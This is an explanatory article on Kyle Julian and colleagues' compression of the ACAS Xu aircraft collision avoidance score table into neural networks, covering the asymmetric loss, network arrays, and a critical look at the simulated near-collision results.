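# Kyle Julian's paper on compressing an aircraft collision avoidance table with neural networks

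## Why did the collision avoidance table need to be compressed?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to manoeuvre in the last minute or so before a possible collision. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family, selects its instructions from a table of numbers that takes up more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced this table with neural networks of about 2.4 MB. In simulation, the final networks led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) than the table, but they reversed the direction of an advised turn somewhat more often.

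Kyle Julian was then a doctoral candidate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, where Mykel Kochenderfer was an assistant professor. Michael Owen worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has worked on collision avoidance since the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration paid for the research. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics* in March 2019.

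### How ACAS Xu chooses an advisory

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses many hand-written if-then rules. The rules interact, so changing one can shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the field. For ACAS X, engineers instead specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is. A computer then works out in advance how good every possible instruction would be in every situation and stores the results in a table. Manufacturers only have to program the lookups, and they can update the logic by loading a new table.

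The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises climbs and descents. Many unmanned aircraft cannot climb or descend as fast, and ACAS Xu makes up for this by advising turns as well. The 2018 paper deals only with the turning logic. It calls the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the aircraft to avoid the intruder, and it describes an encounter between them with seven variables:

- ρ, the distance from ownship to intruder;
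- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, measured from the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- v_own, the ownship's speed;
- v_int, the intruder's speed;
- τ (tau), the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- a_prev, the previous advisory.

Tau represents the vertical part of the encounter with one number, so the table needs several fewer dimensions. This works because the turning logic doesn't control altitude. The table includes the previous advisory to keep advisories consistent, since the system can then treat changing an advisory mid-turn as worse than issuing a first alert.

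Each state has five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second).

The scores come from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how this works for an early version that advises pilots to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The small penalties keep the system from alerting constantly.

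A method known as dynamic programming then fills in the scores by working backwards. It starts at the moment of potential collision, where the outcome is known, and steps back one interval at a time. If Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R the immediate reward, and T the probability of reaching the next state s′, each step computes

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

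The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the best choice at every later step. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that their model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe. Dynamic programming still accounted for all of them in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, because it doesn't have to list each one.

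In flight the remaining work is light. The system finds the grid point nearest to the current state and selects the advisory with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

This rule, applied to every state, is the system's policy.

### Why the best advisory alone is not enough

ACAS Xu uses the scores themselves as well as the best advisory in each state, so the table has to store the scores. A list of only the best advisories would hardly pose a storage problem. Three bits are enough to tell five advisories apart, so the list would fit in 45 MB for the table's 120 million states.

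One reason is sensor error. The system never knows the exact state of an encounter, so a filtering algorithm (an unscented Kalman filter) turns the noisy measurements into a handful of possible states, each with a weight b. Julian and colleagues give the rule that then applies:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft could be in one of two states. In the likelier state, with weight 0.6, clear of conflict scores 0 and a weak left turn scores −1. In the other, with weight 0.4, clear of conflict scores −10 and the weak left turn scores −2. If each state cast a weighted vote for its best advisory, clear of conflict would win. But the weighted average scores are −4 for clear of conflict and −1.4 for the turn, so the system turns. The severity of a mistake matters here as much as which state is more probable, and a list of best advisories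 doesn't record that severity.

The scores also let a table built for one intruder handle several. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a Lincoln Laboratory report on the climb-and-descend logic, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) considered including a second intruder in the model, which would have added at least two variables and made the table at least a hundred times larger. A simpler approach is to obey the advisory for the closest intruder, but if one intruder is above and another below, the ownship may descend away from the nearer aircraft into the path of the other.

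Their alternative, utility fusion, looks up the scores for each intruder separately and combines them before choosing. There is more than one way to combine them, and the choice has consequences. In one simulated encounter from the report, which uses costs, so that the lowest number is best, the figures were as follows:

| Action | Cost, intruder 1 | Cost, intruder 2 | Worst case | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
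| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.001 | 0.00595 | 0.00695 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.001 | 0.00741 | 0.00841 |
| No alert | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

Descending is best when actions are judged by their worst case over the two intruders, and in the simulation the ownship descended and passed safely between them. Adding the costs would have produced no alert at that moment, because the sum includes the small alerting penalty twice, once for each intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos object to summing because it delays alerts when there is more than one threat. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses the worst-case method.

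Designers also tune the system with online costs, which adjust the scores during flight, so it must have scores to adjust. A compressed table therefore has to reproduce 600 million scores reasonably well and keep the correct one ranked first in each state.

### From hundreds of gigabytes to 120 MB

Dynamic programming produces a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The ACAS Xu developers first made it 180 times smaller by dropping grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. The 2018 paper treats this smaller table as the original. Its 120 million states and five advisories give 600 million numbers, or 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

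The table would fit easily on an ordinary computer, but the developers wanted the system to run on avionics hardware that was already certified, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues write that this hardware has no formal storage limit but that anything under 120 MB would do. Getting below that size meant shrinking the table by another factor of 20.

The tables for the climb-and-descend logic were smaller, and Kochenderfer and colleagues reported an early one of about 300 MB. Its states have five variables, while those of the turning logic have seven, and each added variable multiplies the number of points on the grid. In *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Kochenderfer and Monath shrank a 534 MB table of the same kind by storing each number in two bytes instead of four and removing duplicate blocks of scores,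 with negligible effect on performance in simulation. For ACAS Xu, two-byte numbers alone would still leave a 1.2 GB table, ten times the target size.

### What else might have worked

General-purpose file compression, such as JPEG2000 or Huffman coding, did not solve the problem. It makes a file smaller to store or send, but the aircraft would have to unpack the table into memory before using it, and it lacked the memory to do so. The whole table must also be available when there are several intruders to track. Any useful method has to let the system read single entries quickly from the compressed form.

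Julian and colleagues first tried fitting the simplest kind of function to the table, using linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the state variables. Its root mean squared error was 17.9. The scores have a standard deviation of about that size, so the fit was hardly better than guessing the average score everywhere. The researchers ruled out support vector machines, a more flexible kind of regression, without trying them, because the computation needed for training grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and there were 120 million.

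Decision trees were the strongest alternative to a neural network. A tree sorts the states into ever smaller groups by comparing one variable with a threshold at each branching, and each final group stores the average scores of its members. Deeper trees are more accurate but take more space. Trees of up to 100 MB all had a root mean squared error above 3.0 and a policy error (the share of table states in which the compressed version picks a different best advisory) above 6%. This was much better than linear regression, but a single 2.4 MB neural network had a policy error of about 2%, which only trees larger than 100 MB could match.

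An earlier method tried to exploit the table's structure. Julian, Lopez and colleagues called it origami compression in their 2016 conference paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, because it folds similar parts of the table onto one another. They divided the table into 25 subtables, one for each pair of previous and current advisory. They subtracted each subtable's lowest scores across the tau values and stored those scores in a smaller offset table. Many of the remainders were then similar, some after swapping left and right. Where two remainders differed by less than a chosen tolerance, they stored a single copy for both.

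| Tolerance | Distinct subtables kept | Size (MB) | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 15 | 812.6 | 0.34% |
| 0.002 | 8 | 492.6 | 0.36% |
| 0.003 | 7 | 446.9 | 5.98% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 172.7 | 11.61% |

Merging the subtables down to eight adds almost no policy error. Going from eight to seven saves only 46 MB and multiplies the error by more than sixteen. With a single subtable, the system gives the same advice in a head-on encounter whether the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60 seconds or have already lost it, so it gives unnecessary alerts.

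Origami compression could not have reached the 120 MB target at any tolerance. The listed sizes fit a straight line, with a fixed 127 MB plus 45.7 MB for each subtable, so the fixed part alone exceeds the target. Lookups were also about 30% slower than in the original table.

### What the 2016 paper left to do

The other half of the conference paper, which Julian and colleagues wrote with two researchers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, covered the neural network. It already contained much of what people associate with the journal paper, including the single network with about 600,000 parameters, the thousandfold compression, and the asymmetric loss, a training penalty designed to keep the best advisory ranked first. It also included a first simulation of 1.5 million encounters, in which the network performed better than the table it was trained on.

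The network changed the best advisory in only 2.07% of states, but it changed the best two in 23.83%, compared with 7.33% for the most faithful origami version. The second-best advisory also matters in a system that averages and combines scores. Speed was a more pressing problem. In the 2016 tests, one pass through the network took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, and faster matrix software only cut this to 0.077 milliseconds.

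The journal paper first addresses the speed problem by trying pruning, which removes the least important connections from the network. It then replaces the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of tau and previous advisory. The small networks at first did worse than the table on near mid-air collisions, so the paper makes two changes to the training to correct this. It also adds a comparison with decision trees and a larger simulation of 10 million encounters. That simulation used a revised score table because the old one too often interrupted its turn advisories with a premature clear of conflict.

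## How was the network trained to keep the table's preferred advisory?

The single network from 2016 takes the seven encounter variables and returns a score for each of the five advisories. About 600,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the scores and make up the network's 2.4 MB.

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the table's scores. The network has only one parameter for every thousand scores, so the match can't be perfect. Julian and colleagues therefore designed the training to favour errors that leave the best advisory ranked first.

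### The single large network

Between the seven inputs and the five outputs are six hidden layers of simple units. The layers are fully connected, which means that every unit receives all the numbers from the layer before. It multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. These weights and constants are the network's parameters. The unit then applies an activation function, in this case the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

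$$\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. If x_i is the list of numbers in layer i, W_i the weights and b_i the constants, the next layer is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{relu}(W_i x_i + b_i).$$

The output layer has no ReLU, so the scores can be negative. The previous advisory enters the network as a turn rate in degrees per second, with 0 for clear of conflict.

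Without the ReLUs, the layers would together compute a single weighted sum of the inputs, which is the linear regression that had already failed on this table. The ReLUs make the network a function of many flat pieces joined at their edges, and training moves the edges. Julian and colleagues chose a deep network because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. ReLUs also made deep networks easier to train than older S-shaped activation functions did. Those functions flatten out for large inputs, and where they are flat, changing the parameters has almost no effect on the output, so the training algorithm gets little information about how to adjust the parameters.

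The researchers chose layer widths that gave about 600,000 parameters, with wide layers near the input and narrower ones near the output, as in networks for image recognition. They started with five hidden layers and tried between three and seven in the comparison that Julian and colleagues published in 2016. Six gave the best results, and adding more brought little improvement.

They also compared five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters: RMSprop, Adagrad, Adadelta, Adam and AdaMax. Each calculates the slope of the error, meaning how the error would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it. The optimizers differ mainly in how they set the step size. AdaMax, a variant of Adam, learned fastest without getting stuck in a local optimum, a point where no small change reduces the error. It bases its step sizes on running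 averages of recent slopes, so it needed little tuning by hand.

Before the final run, Julian and colleagues rescaled the inputs and scores to a mean of zero and a range of one. This speeds up training when some inputs are distances of tens of thousands of feet and others are angles of a few radians. The program shuffled the 120 million states and processed them in batches of 65,536, adjusting the parameters after each batch. One pass through the table, called an epoch, takes about 1,830 batches, so the full run of 1,200 epochs made about 2.2 million adjustments. It took four days on four Titan X graphics processors.

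The researchers trained the network on every state in the table and measured its errors on the same states. They wanted the network to memorize the table, so this was not the serious mistake it would be in most machine learning, where a network can memorize its training examples and still fail on new ones. However, the accuracy figures apply only to the table's grid points, and in flight the network also has to produce scores for the states in between.

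### Why the usual loss functions fall short

A loss function turns the network's errors into one number for the optimizer to reduce. The usual choice for predicting numbers is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and correct scores. Training with it gave accurate scores for the ACAS Xu table. But in many states the two best advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can change which one ranks first. Mean squared error penalizes that error the same as an equally large one that leaves the order unchanged.

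For choosing among categories, the standard loss is cross-entropy. It converts the outputs q into probabilities and penalizes the network when the correct advisory a* has a low probability:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{q_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q_{a'}}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_{a^*}.$$

Cross-entropy is good at getting the best advisory right, but it doesn't preserve the table's scores. Adding 10 to all five outputs leaves every probability unchanged, so the loss does not keep the outputs near the values in the table. Outputs for different states are then not on a common scale, which is a problem because ACAS Xu has to average scores over several possible states. Cross-entropy works very well for systems that need only the advisory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used it in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* to reproduce 99.65% of the advisories in a simplified turning system.

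### How the asymmetric loss works

Julian and colleagues kept squared error but multiplied it by a factor whenever an error could change the best advisory. There are two such errors: giving the best advisory too low a score, and giving any other advisory too high a score. The factor for the best advisory is four times as large as the factor for the others. If e is the predicted score minus the table's score, and c is the base factor, the loss for one score is

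$$\ell = \begin{cases} 4c\,e^2 & \text{if the advisory is the best and } e < 0,\\ c\,e^2 & \text{if the advisory is not the best and } e > 0,\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The 2018 paper describes this rule in words and gives no value for c. (The 2016 version treats the scores as costs, with the lowest one best, so "too low" and "too high" change places.)

The extra factor of four balances the one best advisory in each state against the four others. Suppose all five predictions are off by the same amount e. If they are all too high, the four other advisories incur the extra penalty, and the total is (4c + 1)e². If they are all too low, only the best advisory incurs it, and the total is (4c + 4)e². With c = 5, the totals are nearly equal, at 21e² and 24e². If the best advisory had the same factor as the others, the totals would be 21e² and 9e², and the optimizer could often reduce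 the loss by making every score a little too low.

Two networks with the same squared error can have different asymmetric losses. For example, suppose the base factor is again 5, an illustrative value, and in one state the table scores a weak left turn 0.50 and a strong left turn 0.48. The other three advisories score much lower, and both networks predict them exactly.

| | Weak left | Strong left | Advisory chosen | Sum of squared errors | Asymmetric loss |
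|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 0.50 | 0.48 | Weak left | | |
| Network A | 0.47 | 0.50 | Strong left | 0.0013 | 0.0200 |
| Network B | 0.53 | 0.46 | Weak left | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |

Both networks are wrong by 0.03 on the weak turn and 0.02 on the strong one. Network A's errors are in the harmful direction, so its loss is 20 × 0.03² + 5 × 0.02² = 0.020. Network B's errors have no extra factor, so its loss is 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.0013, about a fifteenth as large.

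Network B is no more accurate than network A, though. It widens the gap between the two scores from 0.02 to 0.07. The asymmetric loss is zero only when every score is exact, so a wide gap does not in itself lower the loss. But the network has far fewer parameters than the table has scores, so it can't match every score exactly, and the loss determines the direction of its errors.

Suppose the network can't distinguish two states and has to give them the same output. The same advisory is best in both, with a score of 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other. Squared error is lowest at 0.50. The asymmetric loss with c = 5 is lowest at about 0.59, because it penalizes a score that is too low for the best advisory twenty times as heavily as one that is too high. If the advisory were not the best in either state, the loss would be lowest at about 0.43. Scores for the best advisories therefore tend to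 come out too high and the others too low, and the wider gaps between them later made the system harder to tune with online costs.

Julian and Kochenderfer did give a formula and a base factor in a later paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They trained networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems that they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. They set the base factor, c, to 40, which makes the factor for the best advisory 160 in a system with five advisories. They also replaced e² with e² + |e| wherever the extra penalty applies. The slope of e² shrinks to zero as the error does, so training on squared error does little to correct small errors, which are enough to swap two advisories with close scores. The slope of |e| stays the same however small the error is.

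With these settings, underestimating the value of the best advisory by 0.03 gives a loss of about 4.9, while overestimating it by the same amount gives a loss of 0.0009. The resulting networks kept the table's advisory in 97.9% of states for HorizontalCAS and 94.9% for VerticalCAS. However, the added term was new, and the value of 40 doesn't indicate what factor the 2018 paper used.

### How closely the network matched the table

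The benefit of the asymmetric loss is clearest in a confusion matrix, which records, for each of the table's advisories, how often the network chose that advisory or another. A network trained with ordinary squared error kept the table's turn advisories 72–74% of the time, while one trained with the asymmetric loss kept them 90–94% of the time.

The network's scores were also fairly accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.923, about 5% of the standard deviation of the table's scores. Julian and colleagues don't report this error for the network trained with ordinary squared error, so it is unclear how much numerical accuracy they gave up to keep more of the advisories.

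The policy error was 2.02%, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million states. The error was higher for turn advisories, and the confusion matrix shows that the network lost 6–10% of them. The overall error is lower because most states in the table call for no turn. For it to be 2.02%, turn states can make up at most about a third of the table.

Suppose the table's preferred advisory is a turn in 20% of states and "clear of conflict" in the rest. If the network gets 8% of the turn states and 0.5% of the clear-of-conflict states wrong, its overall error is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.0%, a quarter of its error in the states where the aircraft has to manoeuvre. A network that always output "clear of conflict" would be right in 80% of states but would never prevent a collision.

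The gap can be much wider than this. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the smaller networks that were later made public. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of clear-of-conflict states but only 57–70% of turn states. These figures don't measure the original network's error, because the tables used in the test have several times as many states as the one in the 2018 paper.

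Policy error also counts every changed advisory equally. Replacing a weak left turn with a strong one adds as much as replacing a left turn with a right turn, and a change in a state that almost never occurs in flight counts as much as a change in a common one. Policy error is a reasonable measure of how well the network copied the table, but it doesn't measure how the changes would affect the number of collisions.

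### Did the network preserve the order of the advisories?

The abstract of the 2018 paper describes the training as "preserving the relative preferences of the possible advisories for each state", and Julian and colleagues kept this wording in the published version. Taken literally, it means that the network ranks all five advisories in the same order as the table. In 2016, Julian and colleagues had measured how often this was true, both for the network and for their earlier origami method:

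| Change from the table's order | Neural network | Most faithful origami version |
|---|---|---|
| Different best advisory | 2.07% of states | 0.34% |
| Different order in the top two | 23.83% | 7.33% |
| Any difference in the order | 37.94% | 18.35% |

The network usually kept the table's top advisory but often changed the order of the others. In about 22% of states, its top advisory matched the table's but its second did not. In more than a third of states, at least two advisories were in a different order than in the table.

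The loss function distinguishes the best advisory from the other four but does not distinguish among those four. The penalty for overestimating the fourth-best advisory is the same whether or not the error moves it ahead of the third. Julian and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the loss function did little to keep the other advisories in order.

Some of these changes are probably trivial, because swapping two advisories with almost the same score makes little difference. The percentages don't measure how far apart the scores were. Such near-ties seem to be common, since even the origami version that altered the scores least changed some part of the order in 18.35% of states.

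Other changes could affect what the aircraft does, because training preserves the best advisory in each state separately, while ACAS Xu averages over several states. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the first, taken from the earlier example, the table gives a weak left turn 0.50 and a strong left turn 0.48. In the second, it gives them 0.45 and 0.50. The averages are 0.475 for the weak turn and 0.49 for the strong one, so the system advises a strong left turn.

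Network B gives 0.53 and 0.46 in the first state. If it is exact in the second, its averages are 0.49 for the weak turn and 0.48 for the strong one, so the system advises a weak left turn instead. The advice changes even though the network ranks the right advisory first in both states and therefore has zero policy error on them.

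## How did the networks compare with the table in simulated encounters?

Julian and colleagues tested how the changed advisories affect safety by simulating encounters with the table and with the networks, then comparing how often the aircraft nearly collided. They first compared the table with the single large network over 1.5 million encounters, then with the array of 45 small networks over 10 million.

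### The first test

The encounters came from an airspace encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other. Katz and colleagues explain that developers fit such models to radar data, in one case nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States. The model draws a random starting situation and changes it step by step. Because near mid-air collisions are rare, testers often generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and weight the results to compensate. The first test weighted each encounter by its relative probability and added noise to the sensor readings.

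Julian and colleagues published the results in 2016, along with those for their origami method on the same encounters:

| Version | Policy error | Probability of a near mid-air collision | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 8 subtables | 0.36% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Origami, 7 subtables | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.3% | 0.68% |
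| Origami, 1 subtable | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, and it alerted and reversed slightly less often. The origami version with seven subtables was almost as safe, but it alerted in many more encounters. Policy error was a poor guide to safety. The version with a single subtable changed the advisory in more than a tenth of states but had about as many near mid-air collisions as the original table, though it reversed its turns much more often.

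The network's drawback was that it took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. One pass through the network took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system must issue a new advisory every second and may have to track 30 intruders. If each intruder has, say, ten possible states, that requires 300 passes, or 0.18 seconds. The system also looks ahead to work out how long an advisory will last, which adds more passes, and the certified avionics hardware is slower than a modern computer.

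### Two attempts to make the network faster

Julian and colleagues first tried pruning connections from the network. Other researchers had removed 90% of the connections from image recognition networks without making them less accurate. If the same had worked here, the network would have run up to ten times faster. Julian's team removed the 2% of connections with the smallest weights, retrained the network so that the remaining ones could adjust, and repeated the process.

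Removing 40% of the connections changed the policy only slightly. At 60%, both the root mean squared error and the policy error doubled, and at 80% the policy was drastically different. The changes appeared all over the state space, because a weight in an early layer affects everything computed after it. With 60% removed, the network would still do 40% of the multiplications, so it could run at most two and a half times faster. The real gain would be smaller, since the program also has to keep track of which connections remain.

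The second approach was an array of 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine tau values and five previous advisories. The system runs only the network that fits the current state. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 45 units and five outputs, for a total of 10,850 parameters, about a fiftieth of the large network's. All 45 together have about 490,000 parameters, so the array needs no more storage than the large network.

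The small networks were also quicker to train. Each took about two hours, and four graphics processors could train the whole array in one day instead of four days. However, training at one tau value could no longer improve the scores at another.

The array took 0.97 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues did not need pruning. But this ratio depends heavily on the computer. Boniol and colleagues timed a publicly released small network and a larger ACAS Xu table on 10 million random states. On a desktop computer, the network took 1.6 microseconds on average and the table took 123 microseconds. On four embedded boards, the network took between 72 and 514 microseconds, and the table did not fit into memory.

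### The second test

For the second test, Julian and colleagues used the updated table, which was meant to reduce split advisories (turns interrupted by a premature clear of conflict). They added the probability of a split to their measures, trained new networks on the updated table and simulated 10 million encounters:

| Version | Near mid-air collision | Alert | Reversal | Split | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
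| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% | 1 |
| First network array | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% | 0.97 |
| Array without the clear-of-conflict penalty in training | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% | 0.97 |
| Array also trained with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% | 0.97 |

The figures cannot be compared with those of the first test, because both the table and the set of encounters changed. The table's reversal rate, for example, is more than three times as high as before.

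The first array of networks performed worse than the table, with 25% more near mid-air collisions and 76% more reversals, although it alerted less often. Julian and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the training and fixed them one at a time.

### Removing a jump in the scores

The first problem was a penalty in the table. If the system has already advised a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict". This keeps the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision.

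Most penalties in the table spread to neighbouring states during dynamic programming, so the scores change gradually. This penalty does not spread, because once the system declares clear of conflict, that becomes the previous advisory in the next step and the penalty no longer applies. The result is a band of states with sharp edges. Far from the intruder, clear of conflict scores about 0 outside the band and −15 or lower inside it.

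Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at 500 feet per second each, and the intruder is 20,000 feet ahead and 3,900 feet to the left. They will pass 3,900 feet apart in 20 seconds, so the penalty applies. If the intruder is 4,100 feet to the left, the penalty doesn't apply. A network is a continuous function, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope. Fitting the slope takes up many of the network's parameters, and the scores become less accurate elsewhere too.

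The remedy was to subtract the penalty from the training data and add it back to the network's output during flight. This is possible because the penalty depends on a distance that the system can calculate directly from the state variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_x &= v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own}, \qquad \Delta_y = v_{int}\sin\psi,\\
t &= -\frac{\rho\cos\theta\,\Delta_x + \rho\sin\theta\,\Delta_y}{\Delta_x^2+\Delta_y^2},\\
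d &= \sqrt{(\rho\cos\theta + t\Delta_x)^2 + (\rho\sin\theta + t\Delta_y)^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here Δ_x and Δ_y are the components of the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship, t is the time until the aircraft are closest, and d is the distance between them at that moment. If d is below 4,000 feet and the previous advisory was a turn, the system applies the penalty.

With this change, the probability of a near mid-air collision fell from 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴, which closed three quarters of the gap to the table. Reversals fell only from 4.75% to 4.35%.

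### Training with online costs

Online costs help explain the remaining reversals. The flying system uses these costs to adjust the scores before it chooses an advisory. One important cost lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns when the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that the system does not end strong turns too early. This cost enlarged the region of strong turns in the table's policy but had much less effect on the networks' policies, which had looked very similar to the table's before the adjustment.

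The asymmetric loss caused this by leaving wider gaps between scores. In the earlier example, the table gave a weak left turn 0.50 and a strong left turn 0.48, while network B gave them 0.53 and 0.46. If an online cost subtracts 0.05 from the weak turn, the table's scores become 0.45 and 0.48, so the strong turn now scores higher. Network B's scores become 0.48 and 0.46, so the weak turn still scores higher. The aircraft uses the scores with the cost included, so the table and the network would give it different advice even though they ranked the turns the same way before the cost was applied.

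Julian and colleagues kept the same target scores but changed which advisory the loss function treats as best, choosing it after adding the online costs to the table's scores. In the example, the strong turn now counts as best, so both of network B's errors are in the harmful direction. With the illustrative base factor of 5, its loss rises from 0.0013 to 20 × 0.02² + 5 × 0.03² = 0.0125. Network A, which gave the turns 0.47 and 0.50, now has a loss of 0.0013. After the online cost, its scores are 0.42 and 0.50, and it picks the strong turn, as the table does.

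This second change reduced reversals from 4.35% to 3.14% and near mid-air collisions to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below the table's figure. However, designers may have to retrain the networks after a small change to the online costs, a disadvantage that Julian and colleagues do not discuss. Online costs are supposed to let designers tune the system without recomputing the table, but these networks are fitted to one set of costs. Large costs are less of a problem because they outweigh any widened gap. ACAS X uses such costs to coordinate two equipped aircraft, for instance when one sends the other the message "Do Not Turn Left".

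The split rate rose with each repair, from 7.01% to 8.01%, but the networks also alerted more often. The split rate divided by the alert rate is about 12% for all three network arrays and 14% for the table, so the increase seems to come from the additional alerts.

### Did the network improve safety?

The abstract of the 2018 paper says the network "improves the safety and efficiency of the collision avoidance system", and Julian and colleagues kept this sentence in the published version. The preprint's conclusion makes a weaker claim, that the compressed versions perform as well as the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a later paper on similar networks, also describes the result as "comparable performance".

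The final array had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be chance. Julian and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the chance variation can be estimated roughly by multiplying each probability by the number of encounters to get a collision count for each run. This estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes that every encounter is equally weighted and that the two runs are independent. The typical chance difference between the counts (one standard deviation) is then the square root of their sum.

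| Network | Near collisions, table | Near collisions, network | Difference | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, first test | 232 | 191 | −41 | 21 |
| First array | 1,472 | 1,846 | +374 | 58 |
| Array without the penalty | 1,472 | 1,564 | +92 | 55 |
| Final array | 1,472 | 1,451 | −21 | 54 |

The final array's advantage of 21 events could easily be due to chance. The single network's advantage in the first test is more likely to be real, because it is about twice the difference expected from chance. The first array was almost certainly worse than the table. Reversals rose by 16%, from about 270,000 to 314,000, far more than the difference of under 1,000 expected from chance. Katz and colleagues consider it critical for pilots' trust that reversals stay rare.

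Chance could produce larger or smaller differences than these. If the testers generated extra dangerous encounters and gave each one less weight, the simulations included more near collisions than the count suggests, which makes the estimate more precise. A few encounters with very large weights would make it less precise.

Using the same encounters for both systems also matters, because only encounters that end differently help distinguish the systems. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) compared two avoidance policies for Amazon's delivery drones this way. In 10,000 encounters, one policy led to 81 collisions and the other to 34, with 25 encounters ending in a collision under both. They set those 25 aside and compared the remaining 56 and 9 with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes. A difference that large would arise by chance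 about two times in a billion.

Julian and colleagues do not report how many near collisions the table and the network had in common. If it was 1,300, another 172 would have occurred only with the table and 151 only with the network. Chance would typically produce a difference of 18 between those counts, so the network's advantage of 21 would still be unconvincing.

The 2018 paper gives only the total number of near collisions for each system, so it is also unclear how many each system caused. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) separates near collisions that would have happened anyway from those that the avoidance manoeuvre created. Two systems with the same total can differ greatly in how many they create. In the drone study, 48 of the 81 collisions under the weaker policy were in encounters that would have been safe if the drone had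 not manoeuvred.

### How a copy could outperform the original

Julian and colleagues explain that a network trained to imitate the table could do better than the table because the two behave differently between grid points. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advice changes in steps as the aircraft move. The network computes scores for the exact state, and its alerting regions have smooth edges. Sometimes these regions extend a little further than the table's, so the system alerts earlier.

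The paper describes two simulated encounters. In one, the network avoided a near mid-air collision by alerting seven seconds before the table did, which is enough time for a strong turn to change the aircraft's heading by 21 degrees. In the other, the network avoided a near mid-air collision by turning in the opposite direction from the table.

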